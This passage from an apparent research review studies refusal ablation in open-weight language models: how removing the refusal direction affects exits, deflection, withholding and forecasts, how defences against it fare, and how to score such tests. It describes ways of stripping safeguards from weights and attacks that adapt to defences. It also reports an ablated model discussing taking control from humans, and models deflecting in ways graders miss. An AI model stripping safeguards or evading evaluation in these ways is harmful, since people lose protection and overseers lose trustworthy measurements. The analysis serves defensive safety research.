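Ablation did not change instruction-following in Qwen and made it slightly worse in Gemma, which gave a specific condition for changing its mind 85% of the time after ablation, down from 95%. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the optimism.

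However, technical differences can produce similar effects. In Fafuła's first run of the altered Gemma model, an outdated chat template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it. In an earlier pilot with differently compressed models, ablation appeared to remove low confidence, but the clean Gemma comparison reversed that result.

### Shared representation or collateral damage

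The forecasts might have changed because the models use the refusal direction for caution in general. In that case, refusing a dangerous request and predicting that a stock will fall would share part of a representation. Alternatively, the direction might contain unrelated content that the alteration removed along with refusal.

Fafuła favours collateral damage as the explanation, for two reasons. The original models never refused the task, so there was no refusal to remove. And if ablation simply made models less inhibited, confidence should have risen in both. The first argument is not decisive, because ablation would also remove activity along the refusal direction that was too weak to cause a refusal. The second depends on Gemma's fall in confidence, which was statistically clear but less than a hundredth of the scale. Still, the loss of one common form of caution does not easily explain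 why confidence rose by 0.109 in one model and barely changed in the other.

The usual refusal direction plausibly carries unrelated content as well. In earlier results, ablating it reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy on moral scenarios, and ablating Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised direction reduced Gemma 2's truthfulness less than ablating the usual one did. It would be useful to compare the two kinds of direction on forecasting too. If ablating an optimised direction removed refusal but left optimism unchanged, the shift in optimism would be a side effect of how researchers compute the usual direction.

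A more direct test of the caution account would be to add the refusal direction to an original model. If the account is right, forecasts should become more pessimistic even at strengths too low to cause refusals. The study also had no comparison model with a random direction removed from its weights, so its results don't establish that the optimism depends on the refusal direction in particular. All the altered models came from a single publisher, which has made only part of its procedure public.

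Fafuła also raises a third possibility, that ablation makes models more positive or agreeable in general. Predicting a rise is the positive answer in this task. Asking the models whether a stock will fall would separate agreeableness from optimism, because a more agreeable model would say yes more often, while a more optimistic one would say no.

An informal experiment with Gemma 4 31B is even harder to interpret. Two copies of the original model talked to each other for up to 50 turns, as did two copies of a refusal-ablated version. After a neutral opening that gave them complete freedom, both pairs drifted into similar repetitive farewells, but a simple word-frequency classifier could still identify the version about 80% of the time. When the opening invited them to scheme, deceive or harm, the original raised safety concerns and the ablated version discussed taking control from humans.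 Losing refusal would produce this second difference, but the difference in wording after the neutral opening could come from any other change to the weights.

Any comparison of exits before and after refusal ablation has the same problem, because the ablation may also have changed choices unrelated to refusal.

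## Whether avoidance moves elsewhere when refusal is removed

A model that can no longer refuse might leave conversations or deflect requests more often than before. Ensign and colleagues report the result that most suggests this. Some of their refusal-ablated models left without refusing about ten times as often as the original. Much of that rise could come from how they measured it, and one way of offering the exit gave the opposite result. Other evidence suggests that models replace open refusal with deflection, but it comes from small samples or from models trained to avoid harm.

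### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests and leaves 30 of the 100 conversations, and that leaving is independent of refusing. It then leaves 3 of the 10 conversations in which it did not refuse. If ablating the refusal direction cuts refusals to 10, the number of exits could change in three ways.

In joint removal, exits fall along with refusals, as they would if the model used the refusal direction when deciding to leave. In unmasking, the model leaves as often as before, but more of its exits occur without a refusal. In displacement, the model leaves more often because it can no longer refuse. The table gives invented figures for each outcome.

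| Per 100 conversations | Before ablation | Joint removal | Unmasking | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exits | 30 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Exits without refusal | 3 | 9 | 27 | 45 |

Exits without refusal rise in every case, even when the model exits a third as often as before, so only the total number of exits distinguishes the outcomes.

The clearest example of refusal and another form of avoidance being removed together involves withholding answers rather than exit. When Goel and colleagues suppressed a refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model gave most of the right answers it had been withholding.

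### Three altered versions of Qwen3-8B

Ensign and colleagues ran BailBench on Qwen3-8B and on three refusal-ablated versions of it that other developers had published. All three refused less than the original. The rate of exits without refusal rose from 3% to as much as 31%, but only for some versions and exit methods. With the inserted question, two of the three versions left less often than the original.

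The researchers suggest that the prompts used to find a refusal direction include many that would also make a model leave, so ablation removes part of the tendency to leave. They add that this loss may be narrow and may have less effect on exits described in the system prompt. This could explain why exits fell with the inserted question, but not why they would rise with another method.

The fall is the more informative result because fewer refusals should make exits without refusal more common. A decrease therefore suggests that the models left less often. Because the inserted question comes after the reply, researchers can also check directly whether the model refused before it left. So for two of the three versions, the result looks like joint removal of refusal and exit.

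*What Drives LLM Bail?* found a result closer to unmasking in Gemma-3-12B, since steering along the cleaned refusal direction left the exit rate about the same. But the steering stopped before Gemma decided whether to leave, whereas a change to a model's weights is still in effect at that point. If the refusal direction contributes to that decision, only the weight change would reduce exits.

### Why the measure rises when refusals fall

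For the exit tool and string, the reported rate is the product that Ensign and colleagues calculated for each prompt and then averaged over all prompts:

P(exit without refusal) ≈ P(no refusal) × P(exit)

Ablation is meant to raise the first factor, so the product can grow even if the second stays the same. Suppose a model leaves 35% of the time both before and after ablation, and the share of requests it does not refuse rises from 9% to 89%. The product then rises from 3% (0.09 × 0.35) to 31% (0.89 × 0.35). These inputs are invented, but they reproduce the reported change with no additional exits. A starting refusal rate of 91% is plausible because most BailBench prompts concern harm.

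Averaging over prompts can make the effect larger. Suppose nine in ten prompts are harmful. The model refuses all of these and leaves 35% of the time, while it refuses none of the others and leaves 5% of the time. The product of the exit rate and the non-refusal rate then averages 0.5% across prompts. If ablation cuts refusals of harmful prompts to 10% and exit rates do not change, the average product rises almost 60-fold to 29%, while the share of prompts that the model does not refuse rises only ninefold. Dividing the average product by the average non-refusal rate therefore does not recover the exit rate.

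The product sets limits on the true exit rate. The true rate is at least as high as the product, because the probability of not refusing cannot exceed 1. The altered version that scored 31% must therefore have left in at least 31% of runs if it used the tool or string, and the original model in at least 3%. The original model's exit rate could be at most 3% plus its refusal rate, because the product omits only the exits that the formula assigns to refused requests.

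Exits increased if the original Qwen3-8B left less than 31% of the time with the same method. A rate of 31% or more would be unusual for an open model on BailBench, although rates vary widely between models and methods, so displacement is a serious possibility. The researchers' comparison of the altered versions shows the product and the refusal rate, but not the exit rate itself. The missing figure should be easy to compute from their published BailBench output logs.

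### How losing refusal could increase exits

Removing refusal could increase exits without making the model any more inclined to leave. A model with an exit tool or string can leave instead of replying, so leaving partly competes with refusing and helping. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.90, leaves with probability 0.03 and helps with probability 0.07. If ablation makes refusal a hundred times less likely relative to the other two options, the weights become 0.009, 0.03 and 0.07. Dividing each by their sum, 0.109, gives 8% refusals, 28% exits and 64% helpful replies.

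Exits have risen ninefold, but the model still helps seven times for every three times it leaves. This increase would count as displacement, since the model leaves more often, but it would not require a separate mechanism that responds to the loss of refusal. Competition of this kind could also explain why the exit methods gave different results, because the inserted question comes after the reply is finished, when leaving no longer competes with refusing.

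This calculation simplifies how models choose. A model can refuse and call the exit tool in the same turn, and Qwen3-8B can write out its reasoning before doing either. Researchers could still test the idea by comparing the ratio of exits to helpful replies before and after ablation. If the ratio stayed the same, competition would be enough to explain the rise in exits. If it increased, something else would have to be contributing.

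One possible explanation is that a refusal-ablated model may help with something dangerous, then leave because of what it has just written. This should raise exits most under the inserted question, which comes after the reply. Exits fell there in two of the three versions, so this is unlikely to be the main effect.

### Later training and interviews

One of the three versions is a poor test of ablation because its developer trained it further afterwards, as Ensign and colleagues mention in an online post about their study. Guelmez, in *JOSIEFIED Model Family*, describes further fine-tuning meant to make the models less restricted without harming their tool use or instruction following. Training for either aim could change how readily a model calls an exit tool. If the 31% came from this version, it would be weak evidence about ablation alone, so the two versions without this known complication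 provide better evidence.

Ensign and colleagues also interviewed refusal-ablated models about refusing and leaving in hypothetical scenarios. The models tended to describe themselves as tools for providing information and to trust users to make their own decisions. One supported a user's harmful plan and then added, "I also support the victim's right to safety, dignity, and freedom from harm".

That reply mentions the harm but does not treat it as a reason to stop helping. This is consistent with the model still recognising harm after losing refusal, although the quotation could also be a stock phrase. A model that defers to the user like this would seem to have little reason to leave, which fits the fall in exits with the inserted question better than the rise with other methods. But the interviews asked about imagined cases, and a model's answers may not predict how it uses a real exit.

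### Exits after a jailbreak

Jailbreaks also reduce refusals, without changing the model's weights. Ensign and colleagues found that jailbroken Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B left the conversation without refusing in as many as 34% of BailBench runs, compared with 0–2% without a jailbreak. They conclude that jailbreaks tend to make models leave more often.

They may be right, but the loss of refusal may not be the cause. Each BailBench prompt followed a jailbreak and a reply in which the model went along with it, so the models were responding to a different conversation. Jailbreak attempts were also among the situations in which Qwen left real conversations. Qwen2.5-7B rarely used the exit tool or string except after one jailbreak, which suggests that the content of that jailbreak mattered.

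Only some of the jailbreaks reduced refusals. If any of the others raised the product, exits must have increased for some reason other than a drop in refusals. Researchers could also put the same jailbreak and reply before harmless requests. A model has little reason to refuse those, so a similar rise in exits would suggest that the jailbreak itself was the cause.

### Deflection in place of refusal

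Exit and refusal can occur together, but a reply that openly refuses does not count as a deflection. An increase in deflections after ablation therefore means that the model's replies have changed. The increase could still be unmasking in a looser sense, if the model was always inclined to deflect but refusal came first.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested Gemma-2-9B on 20 harmful requests and 20 questions about itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. They used sparse autoencoders to find 250 features associated with each type of prompt, then ablated the set that matched the prompt's type. GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as an open refusal, a deflection or neither.

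| Prompts and layer of ablation | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about itself, layer 20 | 65% → 40% | 35% → 50% | 0% → 10% |
| Harmful requests, layer 20 | 100% → 70% | 0% → 5% | 0% → 25% |
| Harmful requests, layer 31 | 100% → 75% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 10% |

On questions about itself, Gemma gave five fewer refusals, three more deflections and two more replies that were neither. Khindkar and Povarova describe this as a shift from formal refusal to deflection, but a net increase of three deflections could easily be due to chance. The questions were also not harmful, so it isn't clear that the deflections were harm-avoidance.

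The harmful requests are more relevant, and at layer 20 deflection rarely replaced refusal. Gemma refused six fewer requests but deflected only one more, while five replies were neither. Deflection replaced refusal more often at layer 31, where three of the five lost refusals became deflections. Some replies at that layer changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous.

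Researchers who rely on a classifier based on typical refusal phrases could easily mistake this kind of change for a loss of avoidance. The classifier labelled 100% of Gemma's replies to questions about itself as refusals before ablation and 35% afterwards, but the judge rated 90% of the replies after ablation as still refusing or deflecting. Gemma's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55). Most of the drop in the classifier's refusal rate therefore reflected a change in wording.

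These deflections may be the same avoidance in different words, if one step in the model's processing determines whether it holds back and a later step determines the wording. A steering experiment in the same study supports this idea. The researchers computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and ordinary prompts, then added it to Gemma's activations while it processed ten questions about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but its wording changed. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while adding random directions gave between 1.13 and 2.16.

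When asked for its safety guidelines, for example, Gemma normally introduced itself as an AI assistant. With the direction added, it declined, saying it would not assist in harmful activities. The counted phrases include "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals, not only from more talk of harm.

The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. When the researchers added the direction for questions about Gemma itself to harmful requests, the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. How Gemma refuses is therefore at least partly separate from whether it refuses, and ablation may change one more than the other.

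### Whether a model claims ignorance instead

A model could also avoid a harmful request by saying that it does not know the answer. *Two Refusals or One?* tests this indirectly by comparing safety refusals in a Llama model with epistemic abstention (declining to answer for lack of knowledge). In the strongest ablation, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while epistemic abstention rose from 82% to 88%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The result therefore gives no clear sign that the ablation removed abstention along with refusal, or that abstention replaced refusal.

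The directions for the two behaviours were also nearly at right angles in this model, with an average cosine of 0.049 across layers and a maximum of 0.183. Son and colleagues found much higher cosines for a similar pair, perhaps because their knowledge questions closely resembled their safety questions.

The study's reverse test is less informative because ablating the direction for epistemic abstention had only a weak effect, even though a probe could identify abstention perfectly at the selected layer. The test therefore can't show whether safety refusals depend on that direction.

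A model that abstains on unanswerable questions as often after ablation as before could still falsely claim ignorance about harmful ones. To test for this, researchers would need harmful questions that the model is known to answer correctly in another context. They could then count how often it says "I don't know" before and after ablation.

### Learning to avoid harm without refusing

Models don't necessarily switch to other kinds of avoidance when refusal is removed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a refusal-ablated Llama 3 8B scored 0.76 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance, compared with 0.09 for the original. If the model had readily switched to other kinds of avoidance, its score should have stayed low. The test used only 40 harmful requests, but the gap is large. Although some replies may have been deflections, most of the avoidance had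 gone.

The researchers then retrained this model to avoid harm, and did the same training on a version of Mistral 7B that had no built-in moderation. At each step, the model wrote replies, and a probe scored their activations for harmfulness. Training pushed the activations towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary, while a penalty kept the model's replies to ordinary requests close to the originals.

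The results depended on whether the probe was updated. With a fixed probe, activations moved past the boundary while the replies stayed harmful, and Llama still scored 0.53 or more. When the researchers kept updating the probe, the best version of Llama scored 0.05. The successful versions almost never refused openly. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one deflected by treating "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. Asked for a script to hijack computers and mine cryptocurrency, another withheld help by producing code that looked relevant but could not have done the job. Some of the harmless replies were disrupted text, such as repeated sentences or endless lists of numbers.

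The models still represented harm internally after this training. A new probe scored 0.85 to 0.90 at separating harmful from benign text, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In one case the model turned a request about a bomb into a dessert recipe, and the probe's scores were still highest on the word "bomb". This fits the earlier evidence that a model can detect harm without openly refusing.

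The new avoidance also did not depend on the usual refusal direction. Ablating that direction again changed the harm scores of the models trained with continuously updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07, whereas it raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76. But the new avoidance was more vulnerable to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless conversations alone raised the best Llama version's score from 0.09 to 0.83, but the original's only from 0.11 to 0.12.

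These results show that a model can avoid harm through deflection and withholding after it has lost its tendency to refuse. They are not evidence of displacement, because the avoidance came from new training. That training rewarded any reply the probe classified as harmless, and neither model was inclined to refuse at the start. It would be useful to train the original Llama 3 8B in the same way. If it also drifted towards deflection, the training objective would explain the change without the missing refusal direction.

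### Features that switch on during ablation

Removing one part of a model can make another part more active. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found signs of this within refusal itself in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They studied sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 861 harmful requests, and found sets of features whose ablation often stopped the models from refusing.

Many features in these sets were inactive when the models refused (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). When the researchers ablated only the active features instead of the full sets, the number of requests that got past refusal fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Since ablating an inactive feature should have no effect, Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features switches on some of the inactive ones, which then help to restore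 refusal. They call these "hydra" features.

At least in Llama, most of the silent features were responding to the ablation rather than detecting the harmful request again. After the active features were removed, 74% of the silent ones switched on at chat-template tokens, and about 97% of those did so at the start-of-text token. The user's request comes later and cannot affect that token, so the activity there must be a general response to the ablation that would also occur with a harmless request. These features could still influence refusal, because later tokens can attend to the first.

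Gemma provides better evidence of a backup for refusal, since its features activated on a wider range of tokens. When the researchers strengthened these features at the start of harmless prompts, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher strengths refused to discuss it. The same test in Llama produced only stray uses of "no". As a control, the researchers ablated equal numbers of random active features, which overcame refusal in no cases in Llama and five in Gemma.

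This is compensation within refusal, not a move to another behaviour, because the model refuses again. It still complicates the study of exit, because if an ablation is incomplete, backup features could restore some refusals, in addition to any non-safety refusals that were never removed. Researchers therefore need to measure refusals in the same setting in which they count exits. Ensign and colleagues measured refusals for the tool and string in separate runs with no exit available, and offering an exit may change how often a model refuses.

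A similar experiment could test whether exit compensates for the loss of refusal. *What Drives LLM Bail?* identified a feature that made Gemma-3-12B leave more often when strengthened. Researchers could ablate refusal throughout the conversation and measure this feature just before the model decides whether to leave. If Gemma normally uses the feature for that decision, the feature's activity should fall under joint removal and stay about the same under unmasking. If its activity and the total number of exits both rose, that would be evidence of displacement. Ablating the feature as well would show whether it caused the extra exits.

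## What this means for removing and protecting safety behaviour

Many open models with their refusals removed are already available, so it matters in practice whether they keep any other avoidance behaviour. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with deliberately weakened safeguards on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers, and 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models. It classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, while the rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The counts include models altered by further training or merging as well as by ablation.

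Taking down an original model does not remove the copies that other people host, so a developer has to build in any protection before release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer models were not reliably harder to alter.

Ablating refusal can also change a model's choices on matters unrelated to harm, such as stock forecasts. People who download an altered model only because the original refused too many harmless requests get these side effects too.

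### Whether leftover avoidance protects anyone

A model can keep recognising harm after it stops refusing, as the work of Zhao and colleagues would predict. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes models that had no working refusal mechanism and wrote mostly harmful text, but still encoded harm in their activations. This recognition protects people only if something acts on it. A company that hosts an altered model could use a monitor such as Latent Guard to detect harmful requests and block the replies, although such monitors miss many mildly worded requests. Someone who runs the model at home to get harmful help has no reason to install a monitor.

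Exit has the same weakness because it relies on software outside the model to offer the exit and end the chat. Whoever controls the weights usually controls that software too. Russinovich (2026) similarly argues in *Fool's Gold* that attackers can discard defences that mislead them from outside the weights.

An exit tool could still help where the operator and the user are different people. A company might host a refusal-ablated model to reduce mistaken refusals but still want it to leave abusive conversations. Even then, the user could often start a new chat, and an exit after a harmful answer prevents only further answers. Some refusal-ablated models left conversations in Ensign and colleagues' tests, but the researchers had given them a way to leave, whether the exits reflected displacement or unmasking.

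Deflection and withholding require nothing from the operator because they happen in the reply itself. If a refusal-ablated model often gave wrong answers to dangerous questions, its help would be less useful. Russinovich measured how often this happened in eight ordinary refusal-ablated models, as a comparison for a new defence. The models answered requests from two public test sets about chemical, biological and related hazards, and a language model judged whether each answer contained an error serious enough to make the procedure fail.

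Only 2–3% of Gemma 4 31B's answers contained such an error, compared with 45–55% for gpt-oss-20b and between 2% and 32% for the other six models. Gemma also almost never refused, so little avoidance of any kind remained. The errors in gpt-oss-20b could be withholding, but they could also come from missing knowledge or from damage caused by the ablation. Asking for the same facts for a harmless purpose would help separate these explanations.

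Russinovich then trained models to give wrong answers once they lose refusal, a deliberate form of displacement. The training simulated an ablation and rewarded the model for answering hazardous requests fluently but with a critical element wrong. It also kept refusals and ordinary replies close to the original model's when no ablation was active.

A simpler experiment shows that training can tie a behaviour to the loss of refusal. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase, either with the simulated ablation active or without it. After training with the simulation, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of replies before a real ablation and 99.98% afterwards. After training without it, the figures were 78.31% before and 0.14% afterwards.

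Seven of the eight models met the study's preset criteria for wrong answers. After ablation, 51–90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a serious error, 27–84 percentage points more than in undefended versions. But repeated sampling recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of test requests in Qwen3-14B and 62.5% in Qwen3.5-27B. The defence also does not help if the original weights are public, or if someone bypasses refusal with a prompt instead of changing the weights.

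Honest users have no way to spot these errors, so a chemist who downloads an altered model without knowing its history could act on a false safety limit. The errors also spread somewhat beyond harmful requests. On ordinary questions about laboratory protocols, the defence lowered accuracy after ablation by an average of 2.9 percentage points, and by 9.8 points in gpt-oss-20b. An audit also found that errors may have increased the hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models.

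Leftover avoidance is therefore a poor substitute for refusal. Three other defences are designed to make refusal harder to bypass or remove, drawing on research into how models represent it.

### Linking the recognition of harm to refusal

*HARC* addresses jailbreaks that exploit the gap between recognising harm and refusing. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful role-play attacks left the harm reading high at the end of the prompt but lowered the refusal reading. Attacks that reworded the request did the opposite, and attacks that hid it in computer code lowered both. During the role-play and rewording attacks, both readings became strong once the model was writing its harmful reply, too late to stop it.

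The HARC method therefore trains the model at both points. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − harm reading) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal reading)

where each reading is the cosine between the activation and the relevant direction. A harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.2 give a penalty of 0 + 0.3. For harmless requests, the training penalises any positive reading. It also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests openly and keeps its other replies close to the original's.

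This formula pushes both readings up on harmful requests but doesn't make either depend on the other, so any link between them has to form indirectly. The two directions became more similar in the trained layers, which is some evidence that a link formed.

The researchers tested the method with four kinds of jailbreak. The appendix defines their main measure, which they call an attack success rate, as an average harm rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how often the models wrongly refused requests from two test sets.

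| Model | Harm score | Wrong refusals, XSTest | Wrong refusals, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

Harm scores fell sharply in all four models, and average scores on tests of general ability barely changed. Wrong refusals mostly fell in the small models but rose in the large ones, including a more than fivefold increase on CoCoNot in Qwen2.5 72B. The disruption to ordinary use may therefore grow with model size.

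Part of the benefit came from ordinary refusal training. On three of the jailbreaks, refusal training and the term that preserves other replies lowered Llama 3.1 8B's harm score from 0.492 to 0.233 without coupling. Adding coupling lowered it further to 0.120. By this comparison, coupling accounts for about 30% of the total drop in Llama and half in Qwen2.5 7B.

The harm score also doesn't show how the models avoided harm. The judge gave its best rating to any reply that "declines or redirects", so HARC may have increased deflection as well as refusal.

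HARC is meant to resist attacks made through prompts, and its tests did not include ablating the refusal direction. Further training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour. Coupling harm recognition to refusal might even make ablation more damaging, because ablating one direction removes more of another when the two are closely aligned. Ablating the refusal direction in a HARC model could then also remove some of its recognition of harm, leaving less for a monitor to detect. Measuring the model's recognition of harm before and after ablation would test this.

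### Disguising the refusal direction

Researchers can find the refusal direction easily because harmful requests change a model's activations in a consistent way. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to disguise that change. In the simplest case, Truong edits a layer so that its output y becomes

y' = y − (y·r)r + (y·r)a

where r is the refusal direction and a is a random vector, the alias. The first part of the formula is ordinary ablation, and the last term puts the refusal signal back along the alias. Truong then adjusts later layers to respond to the alias as they used to respond to the original signal. The model should still refuse, but a difference in means should capture less of what makes it refuse.

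Truong tested this on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B by recomputing the refusal direction after the edit and then ablating it. Higher scores mean more refusal, but the scores are not percentages.

| Model | Original, before ablation | Original, after ablation | With aliases, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 7.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | −1.31 |

Gemma gained far more from the defence than Llama, although Truong takes Gemma's negative score as a sign that the ablation still partly worked. Llama was an easier test because its score stayed well above zero even without the defence. Truong also reports that at most 1% of outputs from the models with aliases were harmful. The rates for the original models were similar, at no more than 2%, so these figures appear to come from tests before ablation. They do not measure how much harmful help the protected models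 gave afterwards.

Editing the models impaired ordinary use only slightly in Llama, where accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70.2% to 68.8%. In Gemma, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 33.6%, which would rule out many uses. Truong did not measure whether the edited models refused more harmless requests.

Aliases don't help if the original weights are already public, because anyone can alter those instead. Truong also tested only one kind of ablation. The alias still carries the refusal signal, so an attack that adapts to the defence might find it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports this weakness in a related defence that misleads the search for the direction. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it up to 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the best trained defence in the paper.

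### Spreading refusal over a longer reply

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to remove because models express it in short, formulaic replies. They trained three models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why the request is unethical. For example, a model asked about faking email addresses for fraud first explains what email spoofing is. The researchers expected this to spread the refusal signal over more directions.

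The training data combined 4,289 harmful requests with 5,711 ordinary ones. The researchers then ablated each model's refusal direction and tested the model on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusals before and after ablation, original | Refusals before and after ablation, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
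| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

These differences are large, but replies were counted as "refusals" if a language model classified them as safe, so the counts could include deflections, useless answers and broken text. After ablation, 10.9% of the replies from the Llama model with longer refusals were incoherent. A second classifier gave similar rates, but it also classified replies by safety rather than by whether they were refusals.

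The comparison also lacks an important control, which would be models trained on the same harmful requests but with short refusals. The researchers compared their models with the originals, so some of the gain may come from extra refusal training rather than the length of the replies.

The paper attributes this result to the distance between activations on harmful and harmless requests, which ablation reduced less in its models with longer refusals. Distance alone cannot be what preserves refusal, however, because after ablation the distance in Llama was larger in the original model (83.3) than in the model with longer refusals (61.0), yet the original refused far less.

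Alternatively, the training may delay refusal. If a reply to a harmful request starts with a neutral overview, the activations just before the reply may contain less information about whether the model will refuse. The defence would then depend on where people look for refusal, and it might not resist other kinds of ablation.

Before ablation, the new training lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. After ablation, the Llama model with the new training scored 41.8%, compared with 46.8% for the original Llama model, so removing refusal damaged other abilities more in the newly trained model. That might discourage some people from altering the model, but it doesn't help honest users of the altered copies.

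Longer refusals take more time to read, and the overview could itself contain information that the model should not give. The researchers did not test whether their models refused more harmless requests. This is worth checking because longer refusals contain both an explicit refusal statement and reasons, and *Refuse without Refusal* found that explicit refusal statements in training data encourage models to rely on superficial cues. Training only on the reasons reduced mistaken refusals and kept safety at a similar level.

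These defences leave the harmful knowledge in the model, and further training may make it accessible again. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical protections for open models as immature. It cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the original training data, so that the model never learns them, may prevent misuse more robustly.

### What a test should score

A low refusal rate does not show that a model is helping with harmful requests, because it may instead be deflecting, giving wrong answers or leaving. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna openly refused 46.0% of harmful requests and gave successful harmful answers to 2.7%. Inside DrugAgent, a research agent, the refusal rate fell to 8.7%, but harmful success also fell, to 1.3%, so it would be a mistake to read the lower refusal rate as a loss of safety.

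The opposite mistake is also possible, because models with the same refusal rate can give very different amounts of harmful help. The figures below are invented. Each reply to a harmful request falls in only one row, and a reply that gives harmful help before exiting counts as help.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusals, per 100 harmful requests | 60 | 60 |
| Exits without helping | 5 | 0 |
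| Deflections | 20 | 3 |
| Wrong or empty answers | 10 | 2 |
| Correct harmful help | 5 | 35 |
| Correct answers, per 100 harmless controls | 70 | 95 |

Both models have a refusal rate of 60%, but B gives seven times as much harmful help. Treating every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful would give both a score of 40, which is close to the correct score for B but eight times the correct score for A.

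A's safety comes with a loss of usefulness, since it fails on 30 of the 100 harmless control questions. The controls also help identify whether a model is withholding correct answers. A attempted an answer to 15 harmful requests and got 5 right. At its accuracy on the controls, it would have got 10 or 11 right, so ordinary error explains only about half of its wrong answers. B got 35 of 37 right, about the same as its accuracy on the controls, so there is no sign that it withheld answers. With numbers this small, the difference in A could be partly chance. The comparison also works only if the controls are as difficult as the harmful requests, and ideally they would be the same questions with a harmless purpose.

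A grader measuring how much help a model delivers needs to check whether the answer is correct and usable, not just whether it looks like help. In Russinovich's tests, a standard grader scored Qwen3-14B after ablation at 0.74 out of 1 with the defence and 0.79 without it, although 91% of the defended model's answers contained serious errors, compared with 32% of the undefended model's. Another test checked only whether answers contained certain content, and when Russinovich replaced correct details with false ones in 24 high-scoring answers, none lost credit.

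Altered models may also agree to more than they can do. Young cites a study in which ablation raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Severity also matters, because correctly answering a minor request should not count the same as giving instructions for a weapon. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers rated each reply's safety from 0 to 3 and separately ranked the replies by helpfulness.

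**Form of avoidance.** Researchers should at least separate refusal, deflection, withholding, exit and broken text. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also classified the reasons models gave. In its tests, models complied 21% of the time and replied without complying 77% of the time. An outside safety filter blocked the remaining 2% of requests, so those cases aren't evidence of the model's own behaviour. Among the replies that didn't comply, 70% gave ethical reasons and 23% refused without giving a reason. If a test includes an exit tool, researchers should measure refusals with the tool available.

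Tests on harmless controls need to measure accuracy as well as mistaken refusals, because a defence can also make a model deflect harmless questions or answer them wrongly. HARC's results on wrong refusals and Russinovich's results on laboratory questions measure different side effects, and a low score on one does not rule out the other.

The graders need checking too. Young reports published figures for how closely graders agree with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Matching refusal phrases scored 0.37, a widely used safety classifier 0.61, and language models trained as judges about 0.81. People should therefore label a sample of replies from both the original and the altered model, especially since altered models may avoid harm in words the grader has not seen.

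For open models, the test should also cover modified versions that other people could make. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Comparing the same three scores before and after such fine-tuning would show whether a model that stops refusing also starts giving correct harmful help.
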